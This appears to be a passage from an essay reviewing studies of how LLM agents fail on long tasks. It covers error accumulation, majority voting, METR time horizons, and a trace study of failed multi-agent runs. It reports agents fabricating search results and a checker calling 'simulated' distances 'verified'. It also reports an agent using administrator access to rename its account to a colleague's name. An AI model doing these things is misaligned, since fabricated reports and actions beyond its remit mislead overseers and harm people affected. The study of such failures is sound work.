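Gemma3-12B did much better with one written-out chain of reasoning than with a majority vote among many direct answers that used the same total number of tokens. The vote did only marginally better than a single direct answer. Repeated direct answers probably fail in similar ways, whereas reasoning breaks the calculation into parts that the model can do.

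*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that errors also accumulate when models write out repetitive work in one reply. The tasks were shifting each letter of a string, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of operators from quantum mechanics. If errors were independent, doubling the length would square the success rate, so 90% would become 81%. Success fell faster than that on all 19 combinations of model and task, and it collapsed at lengths between 7 and 344 symbols. The models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no tools. A calculator would remove most of these errors, and a fresh call for each step might too, since MAKER's error rate per move stayed stable as the puzzle grew.

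### Where failed runs go wrong

Agents in real use can fail in more ways than a running total can. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to the earliest fault that led to the failure. The runs came from public collections and mostly involved answering questions using web searches, files and code. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read every run in full and filled in a fixed set of 38 fields. Nobody has yet checked a sample of its records by hand, but in the 88 runs with human labels, the step it chose was within one step of the human choice 59% of the time.

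Faults typically occurred 18% of the way through a run but surfaced much later. The largest group, 42%, were wrong decisions by agents that had enough information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as results for a search the agent never made, and 11% were observations that the agent misread or dropped.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the contradiction was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The runs therefore often had redundancy, because they contained extra information that could have exposed the error, but nothing compared that information with the agent's beliefs.

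Noticing a problem was not enough to correct it either. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but the usual response was a new plan that kept the false belief behind the old one. No response fully removed the error, but this largely reflects how Wang and colleagues chose their cases. They studied only failed runs and traced the fault that caused each failure, so errors that agents repaired had little chance of appearing.

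The study also asked which controls could have seen the error and acted on it:

| Control | Share of failed runs within its reach |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Written task terms, fixed before work starts | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the actual files or web pages | 43% |
| Rule that stops a run when it stalls | 40% |
| Record of the source of every stored fact | 38% |
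| Human review | 33% |
| Automated tests | 21% |

These are judgements about what might have worked, since nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Rolling an agent back to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it after the rollback. Rollback worked in the arithmetic chains because the instructions were right and only the calculation varied.

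Dividing work among agents introduced additional faults. In systems where a manager assembled a team of specialists, 20% of the failed runs had gone wrong before the team started, mostly because the manager passed on a garbled or different task. Fabrication occurred in 39% of these systems' failures, compared with 7% for the other main system in the sample, in which one coordinating agent directed four assistants. The sample includes only failed runs, so these figures don't show which arrangement is more reliable.

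Some failures came from outside the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of the coordinated system, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A vote among the assistants could not have prevented this, because the fault lay in a part they all depended on.

### What repetition cannot repair

When a model attempts the same task several times, its runs tend to all succeed or all fail. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that this happened in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data. The figure would be about 60% if the chance of success depended only on the model and the task's length.

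A model's tendency to consistently succeed or consistently fail at a given task is clearest near its 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six runs on a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time.

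For such a model, a majority vote changes little. The third of tasks that always succeed still succeed, the third that always fail still fail, and voting helps with some of the mixed tasks while harming others. Retrying until a perfect check confirms success could raise the success rate from about a half to about two thirds. The rate might go somewhat higher, since a few tasks with no successes may have failed every time by chance. A task that succeeds 20% of the time fails six times in a row in about a quarter of cases.

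Using different models would help if they failed on different tasks, just as they mostly failed on different positions in Checkers Jumping. But long tasks are harder for every model, which makes their failures coincide more often. Suppose three models each complete 95% of short tasks and 35% of long ones, and fail independently of one another on any given task. With equal numbers of short and long tasks, each model fails 35% of the time. Any two of them fail together on 21% of tasks. A majority of the three fails on 36%, slightly more than a single model, because voting raises the failure rate on long tasks. If every task had the same 35% chance of failure, two models would fail together on 12% of tasks and a majority would fail on 28%.

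If every copy of an agent receives the same garbled task, the copies will agree on an answer to the wrong question, and adding copies will make that answer more consistent. To catch the error, someone has to compare the result with the original request, which the copies never saw. Similarly, if a plan omits a necessary part, the whole will fail even if every part it includes passes its own check. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 13 faults arose while the system was setting up the task and 24 while an agent was planning.

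Some actions also cannot be undone by restoring the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a published run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier checkpoint would make it forget the change but leave the account renamed. Restarted agents can also repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by giving each request a fixed identifier so that the recipient can ignore duplicates, but an agent writes its request anew and may word it differently. Irreversible actions have no equivalent in the theorems on noisy circuits, because a wrong bit inside a circuit can always be flipped back, whereas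 an agent's irreversible actions need to be checked beforehand. Wang and colleagues could not measure how often such damage occurs, since in 92 of their runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

### Day-long tasks and repaired errors

Agents nevertheless complete work that would be hard to explain if every error were fatal. One of METR's tasks involves training a small chatbot, and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at it every time, while Claude Opus 4.5 never did. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, but that figure depends on a few publicly available tasks and drops to just over 7 hours without them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

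METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. To finish such a task, an agent has to notice that its earlier attempts failed. Errors are easier to notice in software than in most other work because a crash or failed test reveals them soon after the agent makes them, so r in the repair formula is high.

Even in failed runs, agents sometimes corrected their errors. In 11 of the 88 runs with human labels, Wang and colleagues placed the origin of the failure later than the step that people had marked as decisive. In most of these, the agents had corrected the marked error, and a different error then caused the failure. Measuring how often agents repair their errors would require including successful runs, where such corrections should be more common.

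The same agents may do worse where errors are harder to see. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and a program scores them. In METR's earlier studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.
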